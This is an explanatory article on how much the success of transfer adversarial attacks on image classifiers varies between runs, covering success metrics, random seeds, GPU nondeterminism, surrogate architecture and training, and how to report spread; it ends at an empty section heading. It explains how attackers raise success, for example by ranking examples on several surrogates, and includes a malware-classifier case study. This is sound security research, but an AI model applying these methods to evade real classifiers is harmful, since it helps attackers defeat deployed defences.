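# Run-to-run variance of transfer adversarial attacks: how large it is, and how to measure and report it

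## What is a transfer attack, and what can differ between two runs of it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, are set by training on labelled images. Someone who has the weights can usually make the classifier return a wrong label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

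A transfer attack does not use the target model's weights. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, defines it as generating adversarial examples on a local surrogate model and then trying them on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) also requires, as most of the literature does, that the attacker send the target no queries while making the images. Researchers report the result as a success rate. This rate changes when they repeat the experiment, by an amount that depends on which of its many choices they redo.

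### Logits, loss and the perturbation budget

A classifier with ten possible labels computes ten numbers for each image, one per label, called logits. It predicts the label with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three labels, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One can read these numbers, with some caution, as the classifier's confidence in each label.

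Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

The attacker must keep the change to the image within a perturbation budget, because the attack would be trivial if they could paint over the whole picture. The budget is most often a cap on the change to each pixel. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 16 of those levels (written 16/255), so a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 104 and 136. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes other ways of measuring the change, some of which favour large changes to a few pixels, but most work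 on transfer uses the per-pixel cap.

### The attack, step by step

The attacker first obtains a surrogate. In Demontis and colleagues' description, the attacker collects a dataset, ideally from the same kind of source as the target's, and trains a model on it. In published experiments, researchers often download a surrogate instead. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, took trained surrogates and targets from public collections, which let them test nine attacks on 181 models. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, trained both the surrogates and the targets themselves to vary how much training data and how many output classes the two models shared.

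Next comes the computation of the image. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and L is the surrogate's loss. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of brightness change that would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, as plus or minus one, so each pixel moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, the target class, and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that label instead.

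*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses the common settings of a 16-level budget and ten steps of 1.6 levels each. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step therefore reaches the edge of its budget exactly at the last step. The benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks.

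The number of steps is a setting rather than a source of randomness, but it is worth reporting for any run. Suya and colleagues re-tested their adversarial images on the target after every step. With more steps, the success rate of one PGD variant rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, then fluctuated between 70 and 80%. Nearly all of the same images fooled the surrogate almost from the start, so an attacker can learn little from the surrogate about when to stop.

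The attacker finally submits the finished images to the target, once, and the researcher counts how many of them fool it.

### Counting the successes

Researchers measure attack success in different ways. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) computes the attack success rate (ASR) only over images that the target labelled correctly before the attack, which excludes mistakes the target would have made anyway. Richards and colleagues subtract the target's accuracy on the altered images from its accuracy on clean ones. Wang and colleagues compute the share of all adversarial images that are labelled wrongly. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe the "fooling rate" as the most popular measure. It is calculated only over adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate,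 and is the share of those that also fool the target.

Some invented counts show how much these can differ. An attacker makes 1,000 adversarial images, of which 900 fool the surrogate. Target A labels 800 of the clean images correctly. The attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. Of the 200 that A already mislabeled, 180 stay mislabeled and 20 get the correct label by accident. Target B is the same network trained a second time, and by chance it labels only 700 clean images correctly. The attack makes it mislabel 350 of those. Of the 300 that B already mislabeled, 270 stay mislabeled and 30 get the correct label. Of the 900 images that fool the surrogate, 558 fool A and 594 fool B.

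| Measure | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Initially correct images that the attack turns wrong | 400 of 800 = 50% | 350 of 700 = 50% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 42% = 38 points | 70% − 38% = 32 points |
| All adversarial images with a wrong label | 580 of 1,000 = 58% | 620 of 1,000 = 62% |
| Fooling rate | 558 of 900 = 62% | 594 of 900 = 66% |

The attack did equally well on both targets by the first measure, worse on B by the second, and better on B by the other two. These results differ because B's lower accuracy on clean images enters each formula differently. The choice of measure therefore determines whether there is any run-to-run difference to report here, and in which direction.

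A measure's name often doesn't make clear how it is calculated. In their problem setup, Fenaux and colleagues equate "accuracy degradation" with one minus the accuracy under attack, which for target A is 58%, not the 38-point drop from clean accuracy. Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the adversarial images (42% for A) instead of a success rate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) compares the target's prediction on the adversarial image with its prediction on the clean image, rather than with the true label. If the target misclassified the clean image, this test would count an accidental correction as a success.

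Most of the disagreement disappears if the researcher keeps only images that the target labels correctly. Clean accuracy is then 100%, so the attack has no existing mistakes to correct, and the first three measures coincide. Suya and colleagues note that the attacks they reviewed implicitly assume this. However, the set of test images then depends on the target, so retraining the target changes the set slightly.

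### What can change between two runs

An attack's success rate depends partly on deliberate choices and partly on chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates the two for training by defining the configuration as everything needed to train a network (architecture, data, length of training and so on) except the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Changing the configuration makes it a different experiment. Changing only the seed repeats the same experiment, but still produces a different network.

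Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. Training starts from random weights, goes through the images in random order, and usually crops or flips them at random (data augmentation). Many networks are also trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Summers and Dinneen give each source its own seed and vary one at a time, holding the rest constant, which is more careful than using the usual single seed for everything.

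Katzir and Elovici explain how this affects an attack in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of all possible images where a classifier's answer switches from one label to another. An adversarial example transfers if the clean image and the altered one also lie on opposite sides of such a boundary in the target. Training data determines the boundaries where there are many examples. Where there are few, they argue, training corrects little, so the boundaries still depend on the random initial weights. This is true of both the surrogate and the target, so the initialization of either can change the result. The stopping point also matters, because it can affect the variation between seeds as well as the quality of the model. In Jordan's experiments, the spread in clean accuracy between seeds shrank as training went on longer.

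The attack may or may not involve randomness. Wang and colleagues and Awad and colleagues define PGD as starting from the clean image, with every later step determined by the surrogate's weights. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. They did so 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the end points had very similar loss but lay about as far apart as random points would. A different target might well respond differently to these images, even though their loss on the surrogate is similar. Other attacks draw random numbers at every step. The Diverse Inputs Method, which Gu and colleagues describe, randomly resizes and pads the image with a certain probability before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation does not fit the surrogate too closely.

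Two runs can also differ in their source images and, for targeted attacks, their target classes. Awad and colleagues drew 2,000 images, two per class, from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Another draw would have given different images. Wang and colleagues use a public set of 1,000 images with a target label for each, so the images and labels stay the same between runs. This makes papers easier to compare, but it also hides how much the result depends on those particular images and labels.

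The last source of variation is the hardware, which seeds do not control. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel and rounds the results, so the total depends on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the machine works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) documents image classifiers that had different accuracies after training, although their initial weights and data order were the same. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the common neural-network library PyTorch, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across library versions or platforms, and some operations vary even on one machine unless the user prevents it. Summers and Dinneen point out that users cannot seed this kind of noise in cuDNN, the low-level library they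 tested. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%. Switching it off works only within one type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types can reach similar accuracy and still give very different predictions on single images.

Hardware can affect results even when the weights stay the same. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, showed that the order of additions alone can flip the predicted class of an input very close to a decision boundary. They tested a simple linear classifier and networks for graph data, not images. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, studied models that generate pictures from text. An exact replay gave the same picture bit for bit, but using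 the same seed with a different batch size (the number of pictures the GPU computes at once) changed the output in nearly every case. Neither result is about transfer attacks, but such noise could enter PGD through its sign function. Gradient entries of +0.000000001 and −0.000000001 move a pixel in opposite directions, to values 3.2 brightness levels apart at the usual step size.

Many authors download the surrogate and the target, then "change the seed" of the attack. The table shows what that does.

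| Part of the experiment | What can change | With a new attack seed on fixed pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Initial weights, data order, augmentation, dropout; training data; architecture; stopping point | Frozen |
| Target | The same list | Frozen |
| Attack | Random start; random image transformations | Redrawn, if the attack has any |
| Source images | Which images enter the test | Frozen, unless the script samples them with the same seed |
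| Target classes | Which wrong label each image should get | Frozen, unless the script samples them with the same seed |
| Hardware | Order of additions, GPU type, batch size, library version | Outside the seed's control |

When plain PGD starts from the clean image and the list of images is fixed, changing the seed has no effect. Ten seeds will give the same success rate, apart from hardware noise, so a reported spread of zero shows only that the program uses no random numbers.

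### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose five runs give success rates of 52, 47, 50, 55 and 46%. Their mean is 50%. Their standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean, is about 3.7 percentage points. Someone about to do one more run can use it to estimate how far from 50% the result might fall.

The standard error describes how far the mean of a set of runs typically falls from the average over endlessly many runs. Five new runs, for example, would not average exactly 50% either. When the runs are independent, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3.7/√5, or about 1.6 points. Doing twenty runs instead of five would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same, because extra runs improve the estimate of the spread without reducing it. If a paper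 reports "50 ± 1.6" without naming the quantity, readers can't tell whether 1.6 is the standard deviation of a fairly stable attack or the standard error of a less stable one.

Both quantities measure only the variation from choices that the researcher redrew. Running the attack with a hundred seeds on one downloaded surrogate can bring the standard error close to zero, but the mean is then precise only for that surrogate, that target and those images. It doesn't show how much the rate would change if someone retrained the surrogate.

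## How much do results change when only the random seed changes?

The variation in ordinary accuracy provides a baseline. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and changed only the seed. The accuracies had a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, with 1.8 points between the best seed and the worst. Jordan found that this spread overstates how much such networks differ in quality, because their accuracy varies on a particular test set but hardly at all on the wider population of images from which the test set comes.

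The seed changes which images a network gets wrong. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) calls this disagreement on individual test points "churn" and notes that networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ significantly. A transfer attack depends on how two networks respond to particular images, so the seed could matter much more for attacks than for accuracy. Katzir and Elovici ran an early direct test of this.

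### One surrogate, a hundred retrained targets

Katzir and Elovici first tested an attacker who knew everything about the targets except their weights. The surrogate and targets had the same architecture, training algorithm and training images, and differed only in their random initial weights. Using the MNIST handwritten digits, they trained one convolutional neural network (CNN) as the surrogate and 100 more as targets. They then made 100 different perturbations of each of 1,000 test images and tried all 100,000 adversarial examples on every target.

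Each example has an untargeted transfer rate, the share of the 100 targets that it fools. The mean rate was 0.08, and very few source images averaged 0.8 or higher. The mean fell to 0.02 when the target also had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. The standard deviation of the untargeted rates was 0.18 over all examples but only 0.02 among the 100 perturbations of the same image, so if one perturbation of a digit transferred badly, the others did too.

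They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, a larger CNN, using 100 source images with 100 perturbations each. The mean rate rose to 0.36, or 0.23 under the stricter test. The standard deviation was 0.45 over all examples and 0.19 among perturbations of the same image.

In a later experiment, they tested the MNIST examples on 100 random forests instead of the target CNNs. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each grown with some random choices. The mean transfer rate was 0.74, but an example's rate on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with its rate on the CNNs, so success against one kind of target only weakly predicts success against the other.

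The standard deviations are easier to interpret when compared with their largest possible values. For numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)), and it equals that maximum only if every number is 0 or 1. The third and last columns of numbers below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Targets | Mean transfer rate | SD over all examples | Largest possible SD | SD within an image | Share of variance due to the target's seed |
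|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNNs | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 12% |
| MNIST, random forests | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, 0.45 is close to the maximum of 0.48. Most examples therefore fool either nearly all of the retrained targets or nearly none. (The 0.45 must refer to the untargeted rates, because a mean of 0.23 would allow at most 0.42.)

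The last column splits the variance of a single outcome, which is 1 or 0 for one example tried on one target. The total variance is m(1 − m), or 0.23 for CIFAR-10. The choice of example accounts for 0.45², or 0.20. The remaining 0.03, about 12% of the total, arises because the same example can have different outcomes on different retrained targets.

This is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's main claim that nobody without the target's weights can in practice predict whether a given example will transfer. An attacker who trained a few extra VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 could test each example on them and learn most of what can be known about whether it will transfer. The claim is more plausible on MNIST, where the target's seed accounts for over half of the variance, and more plausible still if the attacker has only CNNs and the target is a random forest.

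### Retraining the surrogate

Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. They used each surrogate to attack the same 100 images, with identical settings for each matching pair of adversarial examples, and tested the examples on 100 target models. The two surrogates led to the same outcome in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of cases under the stricter test. When they excluded pairs in which neither example fooled any target, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

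The higher pair of numbers overstates the attack's consistency. Two attacks that each succeed in a random 10% of cases agree 82% of the time, because both usually fail. The lower pair understates it, because the filter removes most of the cases where both attacks fail, which also count as agreement. Still, among examples that can fool at least one model, a new surrogate seed changed the outcome nearly three times out of four.

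These percentages also put an upper limit on the average success rate, which Katzir and Elovici do not report for this experiment. Outcomes differed in 20% of all cases and in 73% of the cases that survived the filter, so about 27% of all cases survived it. Both surrogates succeeded in at most the other 27% of the surviving cases, or 7% of all cases. Adding half of the 20% in which only one succeeded gives an average success rate of at most about 17% per surrogate. The average was 36% in the earlier experiment, which used the same architecture and dataset but different surrogates and a separate draw of images. With only 100 images per experiment, the standard error of each mean is about 4 points, which is probably too small to explain the gap. Either the surrogate's seed changed the average substantially, or the set-ups differed in some unreported respect.

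### Why averages are usually steadier than single examples

An attack can have the same success rate on two targets even if it fools them on entirely different images. For example, if images 1 to 500 out of 1,000 fool only target A and images 501 to 1,000 fool only target B, the success rate is 50% on both.

They also shrink it when the disagreements are random. Let pᵢ be the transfer rate of example i. Whether a newly trained target falls for it is a yes-or-no outcome with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the outcomes for different images are independent, the success rate over N images varies between targets with a standard deviation of

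√( mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N ).

The mean under the square root cannot exceed 0.25, so with 1,000 images the standard deviation is at most 1.6 points. If the mean were 0.03, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 points.

However, outcomes are not independent if some retrained networks are easier to fool than others in general, and testing more images will not average out that difference. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured enough pairs of networks to show how large this effect is. For each of three architectures, they trained ten networks with different seeds and used each one as the surrogate against the other nine, for 90 pairs per architecture. They measured success as the fooling rate on only the images that both networks label correctly.

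With PGD on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 (a common CNN) as both surrogate and target, the transfer rate was 89.89% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points across seeds. That is about nine times the standard deviation of the networks' clean accuracy, which was 0.13 points. On average, 9,085 images fooled the surrogate, and 8,166 of them also fooled the target. The second count had a standard deviation of 104 images, but it would be at most 29 if each image's outcome were independent. More than nine tenths of the variance must therefore come from shifts that affect many images at once, which means some pairs of networks share more weaknesses than others.

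When Ravikumar and colleagues trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, the standard deviation of PGD's transfer rate was between 1.1 and 1.7 points in all six combinations of architecture and dataset. With the Adam optimizer, it ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 points. The highest value was for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, where the attack often failed even on the surrogate. The number of images that fooled the surrogate there averaged 3,288, with a standard deviation of 593. The transfer rate doesn't reflect this variation because it is calculated only over those images.

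Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialization plays no significant role in transfer, but that the training algorithm does. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, changing the algorithm from stochastic gradient descent to Adam raised the transfer rate from 90% to 98%. Their conclusion about initialization fits most of their averages, but it is too strong for VGG11 with Adam, where two single runs would typically differ by several percentage points.

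Separately trained networks seem to share weaknesses from early in training. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) measured the angle between the adversarial perturbations of two networks with independent initial weights. The perturbations began to align within the first few training steps, before either network's accuracy had improved. The alignment is only partial, though. Mądry and colleagues compared the loss gradients of differently initialized networks on the same images and found them "somewhat correlated". Partial alignment would explain why an attack's average success is fairly stable across seeds while its success on a particular image remains uncertain.

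An average can vary widely across seeds even when accuracy is stable. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, all to about 99.4% accuracy, and measured their certified robustness, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no change within a given budget alters the predicted label. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while certified robustness at one budget had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

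Le and Cao used only 100 test images per network, but if outcomes were independent, the small sample would explain at most 5 points of that spread. Seeds that gave high certified robustness on the first 50 images also did so on the other 50, with a correlation above 0.96, so some networks were easier to certify overall than others. They note that Jordan found a correlation of about 0.03 between two test sets for clean accuracy. Certified robustness differs from attack success, and some proofs may have failed only because the program reached its five-minute limit. Even so, researchers cannot infer from stable accuracy that a measure of robustness will also be stable.

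### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

Katzir and Elovici's low transfer rates are largely due to their choice of attack, HopSkipJump, which starts from the source image and a second image from another class. It searches along the line between them for the point where the surrogate's label changes, finds which way the decision boundary faces there, takes a small step and searches again. Repeating this brings the image closer to the source while keeping it at the boundary. The original method finds the boundary's direction by querying the model many times, but Katzir and Elovici computed it from the surrogate's weights, which is faster.

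They chose HopSkipJump because it can produce many different perturbations of one image and because its adversarial images lie very close to the decision boundary. This closeness makes transfer hard. A HopSkipJump image is only just across the boundary, so if retraining moves the boundary slightly, the image is back on the correct side. PGD images usually end up well inside the wrong region, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

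Ravikumar and colleagues also tested attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. On the same ResNet18 networks, 89.89% of PGD images transferred, compared with 5.52% for DeepFool and 3.85% for the basic Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting, κ, that controls how confidently the surrogate must give the wrong label. Raising κ from 0 to 30 increased the transfer rate to 82.91% but made the perturbation more than five times as large. The seeds were the same throughout, so these differences come from the attack and its settings. The mean transfer rate of 0.08 on MNIST therefore reflects the use of HopSkipJump as much as the effect of retraining.

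The spread also depends on the attack. The basic Carlini–Wagner attack had a smaller standard deviation than PGD (0.32 points against 1.14) but a larger one relative to its mean (8% against 1.3%). With κ at 30, the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack had a standard deviation of 2.92 points, larger than PGD's even though their means were similar.

Boundary images can fail even when they aren't transferred to a second network. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, tested a version of HopSkipJump that works on the internal representation of an image generator and queries the target directly. Many of its images returned to their original class when saved with the usual 256 brightness levels. With more queries, the images moved closer to the originals and more of them failed, so the target's accuracy under attack rose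 from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200.

### Which seed recent papers redraw

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment with three random seeds, which is unusual. Their main attack is not a pure transfer attack, because it also queries the target. It tries random changes and uses the target's output probabilities to estimate which direction works. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images against eleven downloaded targets. The target's accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points for any single target and at most 0.3 points for the average over all eleven.

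These runs redrew the attack's random directions and left every network unchanged. Chen and colleagues report a spread of 0.2 points for the average over eleven targets, which is about what averaging should produce. In the basic setting, the spread for a single target was typically 0.7 points, and averaging eleven independent errors of that size would reduce it to 0.7/√11, or 0.2 points. A reader interested in one particular target should use the larger figure, 1.2 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of any standard deviation.

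*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses surrogates trained with different seeds to attack Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. The surrogates had Magika's architecture but different initial weights and a different order of training data. The attack changed up to ten bytes in each of 1,130 files. It succeeded on 90% of files when the attacker had the target's own weights, and on 35% when the attacker had one surrogate trained with another seed.

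The 55-point drop measures how much the attacker loses by not having the right weights, not the run-to-run standard deviation. Measuring that would require repeating the transfer attack from several single surrogates and comparing the success rates. Files also differ from images in that an attacker can change a byte to any value. For transfer attacks on image classifiers, the 90 pairs tested by Ravikumar and colleagues are still more informative, although they date from 2020 and cover only small images and three architectures.

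### Does unpredictability make transfer attacks harmless?

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transferability is "not much of a threat to real-world systems". Their argument concerns attackers who must not fail, such as someone who wants to pass an airport's face recognition unnoticed and would not accept even an 80% chance of success. A high average success rate is not enough for such an attacker, and the experiments do show that few individual examples are nearly certain to transfer.

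Many attackers can tolerate failures because they send out thousands of files or upload thousands of images. For them, the average success rate is the relevant number. At a success rate of 36%, five independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one works. At 8%, thirty independent attempts give a 92% chance. Attempts are closer to independent when they use different source images, because perturbations of the same image tend to fail together.

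An attacker with only one attempt can still improve the odds by choosing which example to submit. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) proposes making many adversarial examples on one surrogate and testing them on several other models. The attacker then submits the example that fools the largest share of those models. In effect, this uses the attacker's own models to estimate the transfer rate from the earlier experiments. It raised success from about 20% with random choice to nearly the highest level possible with the available examples, and in some settings to 100%.

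How much an attacker gains from ranking depends on what they can choose. An attacker who can use any source image can pick one that transfers well, but one who must use a particular photograph can choose only among its perturbations. On MNIST these barely differ, with a within-image standard deviation of 0.02, while on CIFAR-10 they differ more, with 0.19. The extra surrogates must also resemble the target in the relevant respects, and CNNs and random forests evidently do not resemble each other in this way. The traveller at the airport therefore still has no guarantee of success, but "practically impossible" overstates how hard the prediction problem is.

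The first defence that *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers for Gmail is to retrain the target with a new seed and keep the weights secret. This helped against an attacker with one surrogate, whose success rate fell from 90% to 35%. But the attacker could train more surrogates with other seeds and search for changes that fooled all of them at once. As the number of surrogates grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself. Because a new seed was not enough, the researchers worked with Google's engineers to add a secret step that scrambles a file's bytes before the production classifier reads them.

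## How much do results depend on which surrogate model is used?

Retraining a surrogate with a new seed usually changes an attack's average success rate by a few percentage points, while switching to a different kind of surrogate can change it by tens of points. The attacker chooses the surrogate's architecture, its training method and when to stop training. Researchers must train each kind of surrogate several times to separate the effect of such a choice from the effect of the seed.

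In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 under sixteen training settings, with three seeds per setting, and attacked the same targets with PGD. The table shows some of the success rates against a ResNet50 at a budget of 4/255.

| Training method | What it adds to standard training | Mean success rate | Error bar over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
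| CutMix, strong setting | Pastes patches of one training image into another | 13.5% | 0.3 |
| Standard | Nothing | 54.3% | 2.9 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | Keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly | 76.1% | 1.5 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularization | Also makes the logits less sensitive to the pixels | 83.1% | 0.6 |

The sixteen means have a standard deviation of 21 points, while the largest error bar is 3.3. The methods were hand-picked, so the 21-point figure doesn't measure how much a typical attacker's result would vary. But switching from standard training to SAM adds 22 points, far more than changing the seed does. CutMix is a common way to improve ordinary accuracy, so an attacker who downloads an accurate network may get a poor surrogate.

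The training method also affects how much the seed matters. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, standard surrogates fooled a VGG16 target 28.7% of the time at a budget of 8/255, with an error bar of 1.1 points. Surrogates trained with a penalty on large input gradients fooled it 62.5% of the time, with an error bar of 14.3 points. Each error bar comes from only three seeds, but a researcher cannot assume that the spread measured on standard surrogates holds for others.

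Architecture can matter as much as training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested OPS, a 2025 attack that transforms the image before computing gradients, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. OPS fooled two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, on an average of 66% of images with a ResNet-50 surrogate and 95% with ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN. Newer architectures usually come with newer training recipes, so architecture may not account for the whole 29-point difference.

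No architecture is the best surrogate for every target. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, a 2025 attack paper, reports that transformer surrogates did significantly better than CNNs against Mixer and ResMLP, two classifiers that use neither convolutions nor attention. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) proposes choosing a surrogate for each image. Its method scores each surrogate by multiplying its similarity to the target by the quality of the adversarial example it yields for that image.

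### Why some surrogates transfer better

Demontis and colleagues explain these differences with a short calculation. If the perturbation is so small that the target's loss rises in a straight line, a transfer attack increases that loss by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, g is the gradient of the target's loss, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker who has the target's weights gets ε · ‖g‖, because θ is zero. If cos θ is 0.2, a transfer attack gets a fifth of that. In this approximation, the surrogate affects the result only through θ.

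With larger perturbations, the shape of the surrogate's loss also matters. Demontis and colleagues therefore measure how much the loss at a given image varies when they retrain the surrogate on different samples of training data. If this variance is high, the attack may climb to a peak that exists only because of the particular sample the surrogate was trained on, and the target probably has no peak there.

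They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, averaging over ten random splits of the data. Each split gave the target 5,900 training images and the surrogate another 5,900. For each learning algorithm, they compared a complex model with a simpler one, usually simplified by a stronger penalty on large weights. The complex models had higher variance and transferred worse. The p-value was below 0.01 for each of the five algorithms in their significance tests, which is possible with ten splits only if the simpler surrogate transferred better on every split. But the splits draw on the same pool of digits, so they are not fully independent. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did almost as well.

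These models were small, and the neural network had just two hidden layers of 50 units. Demontis and colleagues also warn that complexity can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm. Their result therefore supports choosing a more strongly regularized version of a network, but it cannot show whether a ResNet or a transformer is the better surrogate.

Experiments with adversarial training show that simpler or smoother surrogates are not always better. This defence trains a network on adversarial examples made against it so that it learns to resist them, producing what researchers call a robust model. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared six published ResNet-50 networks trained with different perturbation budgets. They attacked each network with MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that adds momentum from earlier steps, and tested the resulting images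 on Swin-B.

| Training budget (in brightness levels) | 0 (standard) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer success rate | 41.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% |

Training against changes of half a brightness level more than doubles the success rate, but nearly all of that gain disappears at eight levels. The sweep trained only one network per budget, so it can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the seed. But a seed effect of a few points could not produce this curve, and sampling error with 500 images is only about two points.

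Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise and fall to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less between nearby points, so the attack is less likely to follow a quirk of the surrogate. It also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's, as measured by the angle in Demontis and colleagues' formula. As the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while similarity keeps falling.

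They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial examples do not look like natural images, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target. Strong data augmentation also changes the training data, and it reduced gradient similarity and transfer in their experiments. This fits the poor result for CutMix. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since a training method changes more about a network than these two properties.

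### When training stops

An attacker can also get a better surrogate by stopping its training early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved versions of a ResNet18 throughout its training on CIFAR-10 and used them as surrogates. MI-FGSM attacks made on the fully trained version reduced the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet18 target to 15.6%, while attacks made on the best earlier version reduced it to 2.2%. For a GoogLeNet target, the figures were 26.6% and 5.6%.

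Miller and Vosoughi picked the best version after seeing the results on the targets, which exaggerates the benefit slightly. But nearly all of their attacks had the same best stopping point for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models. Early stopping was less reliable on ImageNet, where it helped most surrogates but made a MobileNetV2 surrogate do worse on three of the five targets.

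*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) links the best point to stop training the surrogate to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Its experiments trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training images, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, the attack worked best with the surrogate from between epochs 51 and 55. Moving the drop in learning rate to another epoch moved this peak with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. On ImageNet, with drops at epochs 30 and 60, the peak came within seven epochs of a drop for all but two targets, both transformers.

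Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates three times on data with mostly fragile features, which are patterns that do not survive small changes to the image. The surrogates' transfer rates peaked and then declined during training, like those of ordinary surrogates. This result conflicts with an earlier explanation of the decline, that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones only later. If that were so, surrogates trained on mostly fragile features should have kept improving as training continued.

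They propose instead that the drop in learning rate lets training settle briefly in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, before it moves into a sharper one. In support of this, SAM, which steers training toward flat regions throughout, beat early stopping by up to 28.8 points. Zhang and colleagues found that flatness with respect to the weights brought only small and unstable gains in smoothness with respect to the pixels. In their experiments, SAM's main strength was making the surrogate's gradients more similar to those of other networks.

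### Robust surrogates and the perturbation budget

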